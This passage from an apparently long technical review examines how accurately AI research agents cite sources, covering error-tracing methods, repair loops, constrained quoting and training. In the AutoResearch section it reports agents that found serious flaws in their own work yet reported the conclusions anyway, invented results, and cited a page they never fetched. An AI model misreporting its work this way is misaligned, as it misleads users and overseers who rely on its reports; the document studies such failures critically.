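GPT-5's citation accuracy was 48 points higher in research mode than in search mode, a larger gap than those between most models in the other comparisons. The company may have used different versions of the model for the two modes, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the search process. At the other three services, citation accuracy changed by at most nine points, while the share of unsupported statements more than doubled. A service can cite fairly accurately even when its sources don't support most of the statements in its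 report.

The GPT-5 result also casts doubt on Onweller and colleagues' suggestion that citing more makes models less accurate. Research mode was far more accurate than search mode, although the published averages suggest it produced roughly 200 citations per answer, compared with about 14 for search mode.

These figures are rough. The judge's verdicts on whether a source supported a statement correlated only 0.62 with human verdicts. The results table also lists exactly 87.5% for GPT-5's research mode on three measures, which may be a copying error. The abstract of Venkit and colleagues' paper gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy, but the table includes the 31.4% above.

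### What it would take to isolate size

Two models that read the same sources can differ in faithfulness because one attempts more. Suppose a cautious model writes 10 cited claims, 8 of which the sources support, and a more ambitious model writes 30, with 18 supported. The cautious model scores 0.80 and the ambitious one 0.60, but the ambitious model's report contains more than twice as many supported claims. It might match the cautious model's score if it wrote only its 10 safest claims. When Sainju and colleagues switched off the component that interprets dates, answers became vaguer and both recall and hallucination fell slightly, which may be an example of the same effect.

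If Haiku can beat Opus 4.6, and a 31B model can beat much larger ones, then choosing the largest available model is not a reliable way to get faithful citations. But comparisons across vendors cannot show what would happen to Chaganti's agent if a 14B model replaced the 4B one, because the models compared also differ in training, in how they search and in how much they claim.

RIKER comes closest to answering that, since it gives models from the same family identical documents. It suggests that a larger model would find and combine facts better, but might be almost as likely to invent facts missing from the documents. But the models it tests give short answers without citations, so it cannot show how often they would attach the wrong source to a claim.

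Researchers could test this directly by giving the same saved prompts from Chaganti's 63 tasks to several sizes of Qwen3, with both 400 and 1,500 characters per source. Each model would write the same number of cited claims, and the judge would always read the full source. If the larger models gained as much from the longer excerpts as the 4B model did, exposure would matter at every size. If they did well even with 400 characters, the small model's tendency to go beyond the text it was shown would be a bigger problem than the short excerpts.

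## Traces that locate the step where an error began

Scores for finished reports show which agents cite badly, but not at which step they go wrong. An agent's log can help, because it records what each step received and passed on. But reading logs by hand is slow. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which evaluators needed hours to work out what an agent had been doing. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) automated the search for the faulty step.

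The method is for systems that divide the work among several models. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. The method compares each model's output with that model's own input, whereas an ordinary faithfulness check compares the final sentence with its cited source. If the researcher writes a note that the summaries don't support and the orchestrator repeats it accurately, only the researcher fails the check.

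### Four kinds of mistake

Suppose an orchestrator writing about the bus lane in Arden receives notes of three sentences. One gives the average journey in December as 24 minutes and cites the news item. Another puts the cost of the lane at 2 million euros and cites the city budget. The last states that many cities fine drivers who park in bus lanes, and cites nothing. The orchestrator could then go wrong in four ways:

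| Sentence in the report | Cites | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The lane cut car traffic by a fifth. | News item | Hallucination: nothing in the notes supports it |
| Many cities fine drivers who park in bus lanes. | News item | Uncited input reliance: only the uncited note supports it |
| Journeys were back at 24 minutes by December. | Nothing | Uncited output: the orchestrator dropped the citation |
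| The lane cost 2 million euros, but journeys were back at 24 minutes by December. | News item | Insufficient citations: the budget is missing |

A judge model, GPT-5 mini, first copies every passage in the notes that supports the sentence. Software confirms that the passages appear in the notes, and the judge decides whether they support the whole sentence. If any part lacks support, the sentence counts as a hallucination.

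If they do, the judge sets aside any passages without a citation and tests the sentence again. If the sentence now fails, the orchestrator relied on uncited input. Otherwise, the judge looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the mistake is an uncited output. If there are some, the judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence and tests it a final time to see whether the citations are sufficient.

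A trace begins with a sentence in the final report that its cited sources do not support. The method first checks the orchestrator for a mistake and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it checks the model that wrote the supporting passages, and continues backward until it finds a mistake or reaches the original web pages.

One report included the claim that the US Space Force planned to add tracking data on objects near the Moon to shared databases. The orchestrator had summarised the researcher's note correctly, and the researcher had correctly repeated an answer from the search service. The search service had invented the plan while summarising the pages it found. The report cited real articles about the Space Force that do not contain the claim.

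To test the method, Hirsch and colleagues had two people label each of 50 sentences and a third settle disagreements. The method matched the annotators' labels for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the first two annotators. It also picked the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences.

That is reasonable agreement for six labels (the four mistakes, no mistake, and no citation needed). But all 50 sentences came from the final reports of one system, so the test did not cover verdicts on searchers or researchers. Longer traces are also less reliable. If each verdict had a 76% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three verdicts in a trace like the Space Force one would be right only 44% of the time.

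### Results for three open systems

Using 20 questions, Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to the three open-source systems that led a research-agent leaderboard in May 2026. Nvidia's AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and a 30-billion-parameter model as its researcher. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 mini drafts the report and GPT-5 edits it. TrajectoryKit uses gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, at every step.

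| System | Supported-claim rate | Final errors traced to the orchestrator | Final errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In the two systems with stronger models, most of the final errors are citation mistakes. Some of MS-Agent's occur because its models cite each other's notes by an internal code, which sometimes remains in the final report, where it means nothing to a reader. Hirsch and colleagues drop such citations, so a sentence can count as unsupported even though the system had the right source on file. Fixing this would require better software rather than a better model to write the report.

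TrajectoryKit fails by hallucinating, typically when its orchestrator attaches a precise statistic to a source that does not state it. It scored about as well as MS-Agent on general report quality, so that score did not reveal the problem. The 4% share of citation mistakes is probably too low, because the method tests for hallucination first and stops if it finds one. An invented statistic with a wrong citation is therefore counted only as a hallucination.

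Hirsch and colleagues suggest that a model's capability determines which kind of error dominates. They call their evidence observational because they did not run the same system with different models. TrajectoryKit also differs in design, since its researcher agents hand over text without citation markers and its orchestrator replaces the whole draft at each revision, which gives details more chances to change.

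The same model also did far better at some steps than at others. This table gives the share of sampled sentences with any of the four mistakes:

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft by a separate reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

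The 20B model made mistakes in 15% of sentences when it summarised one page and in 93% when it wrote the report. Lack of capability alone can't explain that difference. The model could usually restate a text it had in front of it, but it failed when it had to combine material from many pages it saw only in condensed form.

The comparison between single-page and multi-page summaries is unclear because the models also differ. AI-Q's multi-page summaries come from a commercial search service, while MS-Agent's single-page summaries come from GPT-5 nano. MS-Agent also copies pages shorter than 2,000 characters word for word instead of summarising them, and copying is very unlikely to introduce errors. Its 0.9% error rate is one mistake in 110 sentences, some of which may be copies.

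In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test on six agents, five of them commercial, with 100 tasks chosen because agents do badly on them. When a cited source did not support a claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved. Between 7% and 21% of claims had support in a source other than the cited one, and another 10% to 15% had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. Overall, wrong citations and invented claims were therefore about equally common.

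The commercial services do not release full logs, so Zhan and colleagues rebuilt them from what each service displays on screen. Some claims that look invented may rest on text that the service did not display. The agents used less of the evidence they found late in a search, even when it was more relevant. Zhan and colleagues interpret this as fixation on early findings, but the model may not have received the late material in full.

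### When the writer sees only notes

Passing notes between models limits source exposure just as summarising pages does. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator receives only its researchers' replies and summaries of individual pages, so even a perfectly careful orchestrator would have published the fabrication in the Space Force case.

In AI-Q, though, only about 15% of the final errors began before the orchestrator. Most errors were the orchestrator's own, judged against the notes it received, but some of those may still be exposure problems. In one sentence about a Japanese study of what people will pay for safer food, the method identified two points that were missing from the notes. The cited page discusses some of the missing material, and Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model already knew about the subject. If the orchestrator had received that page, it could have taken that material from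 the text instead of from memory.

They also tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One removed the researchers' notes and left only the snippets of the pages the notes cited. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Supported-claim rate | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
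| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. If the first two rows were independent, the 5.2-point gain from snippets would have a standard error of about 5.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Both versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. AI-Q's original rate also rose from 58.7% on 20 questions to 64.5% on 50, a bigger change than either fix produced. The gain in citation precision, roughly the share of citations that are relevant to their sentence, is somewhat more convincing.

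Even if the gain is real, it does not show that the orchestrator needed more of the sources. AI-Q already attaches the snippets to the end of each note, so the test only removed the notes. Snippets alone may have helped because they are more accurate than the notes, because the prompt was shorter, or because each snippet belongs to one page and is easy to cite. The one-sentence instruction worked about as well without changing the sources.

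The instruction mainly affected sentences with no citation, which fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's mistakes. All citation mistakes together fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two kinds combined rose from 22% to 47%. This suggests that the model now often added a citation that did not cover the whole sentence. Hirsch and colleagues did not trace the errors in the version with snippets, so it is unclear whether adding snippets reduced inventions.

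### Twenty logs from health questions

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested agents on questions from Cochrane reviews, in which medical researchers weigh all the studies on a question. The software hid the review, so the agents had to reach its conclusion from other sources. The score measures agreement with the review, not faithfulness to the cited sources. It is an F1 that combines the share of the agent's facts that the review supports with the share of the review's main facts that the agent includes.

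The researchers then read 20 randomly chosen logs and found synthesis failures in 18 and retrieval failures in 6. In the synthesis failures, models turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, or gave exact effect sizes that no retrieved source contained. The retrieval failures included choosing old studies over newer and better ones, and using studies of the wrong patients or treatments.

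With only 20 logs, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 70% to 97% for synthesis and 15% to 52% for retrieval. Synthesis failures were still clearly more common. Some models overstated the evidence even after retrieving the Cochrane review, so the search is unlikely to explain those errors.

When an agent opened a page, GPT-5 mini summarised it before the agent read it. If the summary left out the words "very uncertain", a person reading the log could mistake the resulting error for a synthesis failure.

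Jung and colleagues looked separately at DR Tulu, an 8B model trained for research tasks. About 93% of its tool calls searched for short passages from papers, and only 0.4% opened a page. They suggest that this partly explains its poor results. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model they used for comparison, opened pages in 29% of its calls.

| Model | No tools | Tools, review hidden | Tools, review available |
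|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, 8B | not tested | 0.145 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 0.228 | 0.248 | 0.389 |

When the review was hidden, reading pages can explain only a little of the gap between Qwen and DR Tulu. Qwen scored 0.228 without reading anything, well above DR Tulu, and tools added 0.020. Qwen may have retained more relevant information from training. Its training cutoff is not public, so its training data may also include some of the reviews. When the review was available, tools added 0.161. Opening pages seems to help most when a single page contains the answer.

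Another problem was that DR Tulu often failed to write the single paragraph the task required, so the researchers had to take its conclusion from whichever section had a suitable heading.

### A source that the agent never opened

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned published papers into 100 research tasks in which an agent has to form a hypothesis, find literature, run code and write a report. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, producing 800 logs. Experts used these logs to develop a list of 45 kinds of failure. A judge model with access to each run's files then applied the list to all 800 logs. Its agreement with experts, measured on 50 of the logs, had a kappa of 0.75.

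One report compares the ratings that different agencies give companies for environmental and social conduct. It cites a page on Volkswagen's website as the "primary source" for six ratings of the company. The log shows that the agent never fetched that page. It tried two similar addresses, one 15 times and the other 10, and every attempt failed.

Here the log shows definitively that the model was not exposed to the page, because the page was never in the prompt. Fei and colleagues think the six ratings came from search results or the model's memory, but the log does not show their source. The page might contain the same numbers, in which case an ordinary faithfulness check would accept the claim.

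In another log, an agent estimating the climate impact of argan oil found that the key paper was behind a paywall, and used figures for rapeseed and coconut oil instead. In a different log, an agent had accurate numbers from a study of Earth's core-mantle boundary. The study attributed the numbers to temperature, but the agent cited it as attributing them to the rock's composition. More access to sources might have helped the first agent, but the second already had the information it needed to avoid its mistake.

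The agents searched shallowly in 54.9% of the runs and gave citations that did not support their sentence in 19.0%. These rates are approximate, because the paper reports the judge's agreement with experts only overall, not for each kind of failure. The agents also had fixed time and token limits, which may have cut some searches short.

In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work, wrote it down, and reported the conclusion anyway. The failure mostly involved the agent's own experiments rather than its reading, so it may be less common in reports that only summarise sources.

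Invention varied more from system to system than other errors did, as it had in the three open systems. Unsupported claims about the agent's own work were about equally common in all eight systems. But invented or untraceable evidence appeared in 13 of 100 runs with GLM-5.2 and 61 with GPT-5 mini, and made-up results appeared in 3 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 with Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5 mini used different agent software from most of the models, so its high figure may not be due to the model alone.

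### Two faults in one run

The 20 health logs contain 24 failures of synthesis or retrieval in total, so at least 4 logs must contain both. Fei and colleagues found an average of 16 different kinds of failure per run. When a log contains several faults, identifying them all does not show which one caused the wrong answer.

Suppose an agent reads an outdated trial and then overstates its findings. The old trial may have led to the wrong conclusion, or the model might have overstated a newer trial in the same way. The log would look the same in both cases, so the counts of 18 and 6 do not mean that better writing would have fixed 18 answers and better searching would have fixed 6.

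Human labels of where an error began involve judgement. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked the steps that contributed to a failure. When either bad reasoning or an unhelpful search result could have been responsible, they discussed the case until they agreed. Their agreement makes the labels consistent, but it does not show whether a better search result would have prevented the failure.

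Automatic methods do poorly even when the only goal is to match such labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test by Zhang and colleagues on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the agent that experts held responsible in 53.5% of cases, but found the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, avoided human labels by introducing the errors themselves. They had an agent answer questions that take three searches, corrupted the result of one search, and let the agent continue from there. If the final answer was wrong, they used several methods to try to identify the corrupted step from the log.

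In one test, an agent had to name the president of the country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Indonesia. The researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the second search result, and the agent reported that it could not find the president's name. A judge model traced the error to the third search, and two other methods traced it to the first. The only method that identified the second search repeated a single search, left the others unchanged, and checked whether the answer became correct.

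That method was not reliable either. When an obvious fault, such as an empty or irrelevant result, occurred at the second search, both the method and the judge model found the right step in 25% of failed runs. When it occurred at the third search, the method found the right step in 48% and the judge model in 43%. Choosing one of the three searches at random would be right about 33% of the time, and both methods had access to the correct answer.

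In the same experiment, the agent answered correctly in 484 of 584 runs with a planted fault, often because a later search made up for it. Each of those 484 logs contains a real retrieval failure that did no lasting harm. Some of the retrieval failures in the health logs may have been just as harmless. The remaining 100 runs are an imperfect test because Pothuru and colleagues did not measure how often the agent fails when it repeats a run with no fault.

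The tracing method of Hirsch and colleagues has an easier task because it only needs to decide whether one text supports another. But it works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds, which is the last one the system made. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure for AI-Q may therefore include errors that began earlier.

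The effect of the added instruction fits this explanation. As the orchestrator made fewer citation mistakes, the researcher's share of the final errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The change in the supported-claim rate suggests that total errors fell by about a seventh. If so, the researcher's errors rose from 35 to about 46, even though its instructions had not changed. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different numbers of questions, but some of those errors were probably present before and masked by the orchestrator's.

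## What repairs and training reveal about the cause

If changing the writing step removes errors while the source text stays the same, the model already had the text it needed, and missing source text did not cause those errors. A failed repair does not show that the sources were inadequate, because the repair itself may be poor. A repair can also remove errors by deleting claims, which reveals little about why the model made the errors.

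### Repairing a finished draft

Chaganti tested three repairs on the 4B agent's drafts: dropping unsupported claims, rewriting weak ones, and attaching new citations to weak ones. The repair loop used a checking model from a different family than the final judge. These runs used short excerpts and shorter reports than the main experiment.

| Version | Faithfulness | Gold recall | Trustworthy coverage |
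|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 |
| Weak claims dropped | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 |
| Weak claims rewritten | 0.659 | 0.299 | 0.197 |
| Weak claims re-cited | 0.672 | 0.275 | 0.185 |
| Plain draft from gold sources | 0.289 | 0.565 | 0.163 |

All three repairs raised faithfulness by more than 0.2, but the reports then cited fewer of the gold sources. Deleting unsupported claims can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose there are 20 gold sources and a draft makes ten claims, each citing a different one. The sources support five of the claims. Faithfulness is 0.50, gold recall is 0.50 and coverage is 0.25. Deleting the five unsupported claims raises faithfulness to 1.00 and lowers gold recall to 0.25. Coverage stays at 0.25 because the report still contains the same five supported claims.

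A rough calculation suggests that deletion explains the real result too. In Chaganti's main experiment, the published agreement rates imply that the second judge, HHEM, accepted 76% of the claims that the main judge accepted and 27% of those it rejected. A filter with those rates, applied to a draft with a faithfulness of 0.437, would keep 48% of the claims:

(0.437 × 0.76) + (0.563 × 0.27) = 0.33 + 0.15 = 0.48.

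The main judge would accept 69% of the remaining claims (0.33 ÷ 0.48), the same rate that the repair that deleted claims achieved. The loop used a checker other than HHEM, so the close match is partly luck. Still, an ordinary checker could produce the whole gain even if the generator read no better.

The other two repairs are more informative because they could have saved claims. If most of the bad claims had only had the wrong label, re-citing would have fixed them and kept most of the gold recall, but gold recall fell almost as far as with deletion. Wrong labels were therefore probably not the main problem, although moving a claim from one gold source to another that the report already cites also lowers gold recall. Rewriting preserved about a quarter of the gold recall that deletion lost. The model may have been bad at rewriting, or the short excerpts may not have contained anything better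 to write. Repeating the test with 1,500 characters per source would help distinguish these explanations.

In Chaganti's table, coverage is 0.168 for the plain draft and 10% to 17% higher after the repairs. Chaganti nevertheless puts coverage near 0.19 for every version and concludes that no repair beats the plain draft on coverage. The paper reports no significance test for the differences in the table, so they could be chance, but this does not establish that the repairs gave no gain.

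Even a real gain might not mean better reports. If the ten claims in the example had cited five gold sources, with one good and one bad claim for each, deleting the bad claims would have left gold recall at 0.25 and doubled coverage from 0.125 to 0.25, again without adding a good claim. The panel's coverage figures are also not quite comparable with those in the main experiment, because only the panel's are simple products of the two averages.

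The last row of the table, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it, shows that giving the model the gold sources raised gold recall to 0.565 but left coverage no higher than with retrieved sources, because faithfulness was only 0.289. With short excerpts and short reports, better sources alone did not help, and all three repairs scored higher. This fits poorly with Chaganti's view that retrieval is the only remaining way to improve coverage.

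### Choosing the evidence before writing

Repair starts from claims that the model has already made. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system called CAMS that collects the evidence first:

1. A language model splits each document into short claims and copies a supporting quote for each.
2. Ordinary software finds the quote in the document and discards the claim if it can't.
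3. The system merges claims from different documents if each entails the other, and selects the most important ones.
4. The language model writes a summary from the selected claims and ends every sentence with their labels.
5. A checker tests each sentence against its quotes. The system gets two attempts to repair a failed sentence and then drops it.

Every sentence therefore traces back to a specific passage of source text. That passage may not support the sentence, for instance if the model misread the document in the first step.

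Guan compared CAMS with two other methods on news stories covered by about three articles each. In one, a model writes a summary with citations in a single pass. The other, an earlier method called Attribute First, selects passages before writing but does not turn them into claims or merge them across documents. All three methods used Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison does not test small models. The articles averaged about 1,200 words per story, short enough to give the model in full.

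| Method | Claims that people found fully supported | Seconds to check a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 68% | 31 |
| Attribute First | 82% | 14 |
| CAMS | 89% | 9 |

Changing the way of writing removed about two thirds of the unsupported claims, even though the articles and the model stayed the same, so source exposure can't have caused those errors. But some of them may have been wrong citations rather than false statements, because the annotators saw only the cited text and not the rest of the article.

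Guan also ran the other methods' summaries through CAMS's final check and repair. Coverage in this table is a model judge's score for how much of the content a summary includes, which differs from trustworthy coverage. Citation precision is measured automatically.

| Method | Citation precision, before and after repair | Coverage, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 59% → 64% | 0.66 → 0.49 |
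| Attribute First | 76% → 77% | 0.58 → 0.53 |
| CAMS | 77% → 84% | 0.62 → 0.60 |

Repair raised the precision of the single-pass summaries by five points but cut their coverage by a quarter, so even a very capable model can lose substantial coverage in repair. CAMS gained more precision and lost almost no coverage. According to Guan, this is because its failed sentences usually need only a better citation, whereas those from the other methods have to be deleted.

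Most of CAMS's accuracy seems to come from writing from a short list of claims instead of whole articles, not from attaching the citations before writing. A version that wrote from the same selected claims but added citations afterwards had a citation precision of 79%, compared with 84% for the full system. The main drawback of adding them afterwards was that 11% of sentences had no citation. Guan notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the quotes from that of the other steps.

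CAMS would be slow on a laptop because it needs 7 to 14 model calls per summary, and it costs about eight times as much as a single pass. It also relies on exact copying, which may be harder for small models. When Guan replaced Claude with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the share of quotes that the software could find fell from 97% to about 90%. With Llama, CAMS still had higher citation precision than the single-pass method (79% against 52%).

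### Small models that quote

Much smaller models can learn to quote. In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters to answer questions from up to ten excerpts. Before answering, the model analyses the question, judges whether the sources are sufficient, and writes a draft. Its answer includes references with short quotes, in a format modelled on Wikipedia's.

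The training set has 3.1 million examples. For each one, a 12-billion-parameter model wrote a question that a randomly chosen excerpt could answer, and a keyword search added other excerpts. Langlais and colleagues designed several features of the data to prevent particular errors. In early tests, a model trained on a constant number of sources sometimes invented the missing ones when it received fewer, so they varied the number of sources. They also shuffled the sources in half of the examples, because the best one usually came first. In about 5% of the examples, they replaced the question with an unrelated one to teach the model to refuse.

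The two models outperformed others below 4 billion parameters on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and were competitive with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Untrained models of this size had serious trouble with supplied passages in the tests described earlier, so at least part of that weakness seems to come from training rather than size. But these benchmarks score only the answers, not the quotes. The comparison was also run by the company that publishes and sells the models.

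A model that writes its own quotes can also get them wrong. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this while the model is writing. Once the model opens a square bracket, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the sources or close the bracket. Outside the brackets, the model writes freely.

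One of the three models they tested is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the generator in Chaganti's agent. They gave it the right passage for each question, and in one test they added four irrelevant passages. The table compares ordinary quoting with constrained quoting. A quote is "exact" if it appears word for word in the supplied text, and "right" if it matches the reference answer.

| Questions | Exact quotes: ordinary | Exact quotes: constrained | Right quotes: ordinary | Right quotes: constrained |
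|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, multiple choice | 96.4% | 100% | 53.3% | 51.4% |
| General, several passages | 93.9% | 99.8% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| Aerospace | 95.8% | 100% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Aerospace, four irrelevant passages added | 94.1% | 100% | 38.1% | 38.0% |

The constraint made nearly every quote exact but did not help the 4B model choose the right one. In these tests, the model's mistakes therefore came mostly from choosing the wrong quote when the right passage was in the prompt. Exact-match scoring exaggerates these mistakes, as it did in Pandey's test. On a fourth set of questions, which ask for longer medical explanations, only 62% of the model's quotes were exact without the constraint, so copying can also be a problem with some material.

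The results for the other models were less uniform. Mistral-Nemo's average share of right quotes across four question sets rose from 24% to 28%, so the constraint apparently helped it choose quotes as well as copy them.

A model can still use an exact quote to support a false conclusion. For example, it could copy the sentence about Arden's first month perfectly and cite it as evidence that the bus lane permanently shortened journeys. The main drawback is slower answers. The 4B model averaged 2.9 seconds per answer instead of 1.3, and 4.3 instead of 0.8 with the irrelevant passages. The share of answers that quoted a correct answer hardly changed, at 50.6% against 51.5%. The test did not measure how many of the right sources a longer report would cite.

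### Training an 8-billion-parameter agent to cite

DR Tulu, the 8B agent that did poorly on the health questions in the previous section, provides the strongest evidence that citing can be trained. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025, *DR Tulu*) trained it from Qwen3-8B in two stages. They first trained it to imitate about 16,000 examples of research and writing, most of them by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions, in which a judge model scored several attempts at each question and training made the better ones more likely. Many of these questions came from users of OpenScholar, an earlier system that answers questions using scientific papers.

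The judge scored content against a list of criteria that changed as the model improved. A separate reward covered citations. For each claim, the judge gave 1, 0.5 or 0 for how fully the cited snippets supported it, and 1 or 0 for whether they were relevant. Claims that needed a citation but had none scored 0. The reward combined these scores with the share of citations that pointed to a real snippet:

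citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of valid citations.

The table shows results on ScholarQA, a set of questions about scientific literature scored partly on citation quality, along with the average over four benchmarks. The systems in the middle four rows all use the search tools built for DR Tulu.

| System | ScholarQA | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, given ten search snippets | 40.4 | 36.5 |
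| Qwen3-8B with the tools | 57.2 | 31.9 |
| After imitation | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning (DR Tulu) | 88.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 with the same tools | 61.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 with its own search | 74.8 | 65.8 |

Giving the untrained 8B model better search tools lowered its average score, so access to sources was not its main problem. Training then doubled the average. On ScholarQA, reinforcement learning raised citation precision by 25.2 points and citation recall, which is close to the supported-claim rate, by 20.0. The two content measures rose by 11.0 and 7.8 points. These four gains average 16.0 points, which equals the rise in the overall score, so better citations account for about 70% of the improvement.

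The agent did not need longer excerpts for this. On ScholarQA, 90% of its searches used a tool that returns paragraphs from papers, and the tool worked the same way before and after training.

The experiment does not fully separate training's effect on writing from its effect on searching. Shao and colleagues let the trained and untrained models choose their own queries instead of giving them identical passages, so the trained model may have found paragraphs that were easier to cite. Their other experiments vary the training data, the criteria and the judge, and in each case both searching and writing could change.

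Shao and colleagues' training run suggests that citing is partly a separate skill. They switched off the citation reward after 650 of the 4,000 steps because it slowed training and no longer seemed to help, then switched it back on for the last 650 because citations had become worse. In a shorter comparison, though, versions trained with and without the reward performed about equally well.

The comparison with GPT-5 also somewhat favours DR Tulu, which was trained on similar questions with a reward much like the benchmark's citation scores, while GPT-5 was not trained for this format. GPT-5 still scored higher on a set of general research questions with the same tools, at 50.3 against 45.4. The citation result shows that an 8B model can learn to cite well in a familiar kind of task, but not that it matches GPT-5 at research.

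A further test used 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants that were not used in training. Systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini gave more correct final answers than DR Tulu, but DR Tulu was competitive with them on the share of cited statements that their sources supported. This share is close to a measure of faithfulness, but the judge was instructed to accept a source with only a title if the title seemed relevant, and it checked only the words inside the citation marks.

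The second weakness affects one of DR Tulu's published answers, about a gene variant linked to migraine. Many of the answer's main statements are outside the citation marks, and each is followed by a short cited sentence that restates something from a source. For example, the answer recommends laboratory tests of how the variant affects calcium currents, then cites a source for the remark that the need for such tests is stressed in variant catalogues. A judge can accept that remark without checking the recommendation.

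Even with these reservations, the gains are too large to fit the idea that 8B models can't cite well. Whether a 4B model would gain as much is unknown. Training also takes far more compute than showing longer excerpts, since the reinforcement learning took about 27,000 GPU hours.

### A small model as its own checker

Chaganti had expected the repairs to disappoint, partly because of a 2024 paper by Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues. *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* found that small models could correct themselves only with a strong outside checker. That result was for reasoning problems, and the models tested are now more than two years old.

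The DR Tulu experiments are more encouraging, at least for training. In one run, Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models that wrote the scoring criteria and served as judge with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the ScholarQA score had risen from 72.3 to 85.3, compared with 85.8 using the GPT models. The average over the four benchmarks rose by 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B and 5.7 with the GPT models.

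This does not contradict the 2024 result. The judge scored several attempts, and training repeated the process thousands of times, so the judge could make many mistakes and still improve the model. An agent that repairs a single report does not have that room for error. GPT-5 had also supplied most of the examples for the imitation stage, so the model had not learned to cite entirely on its own. But checking a claim against a few snippets is easier than writing a report from many sources, and an 8B model was evidently good enough at it to train a copy of itself to cite better.
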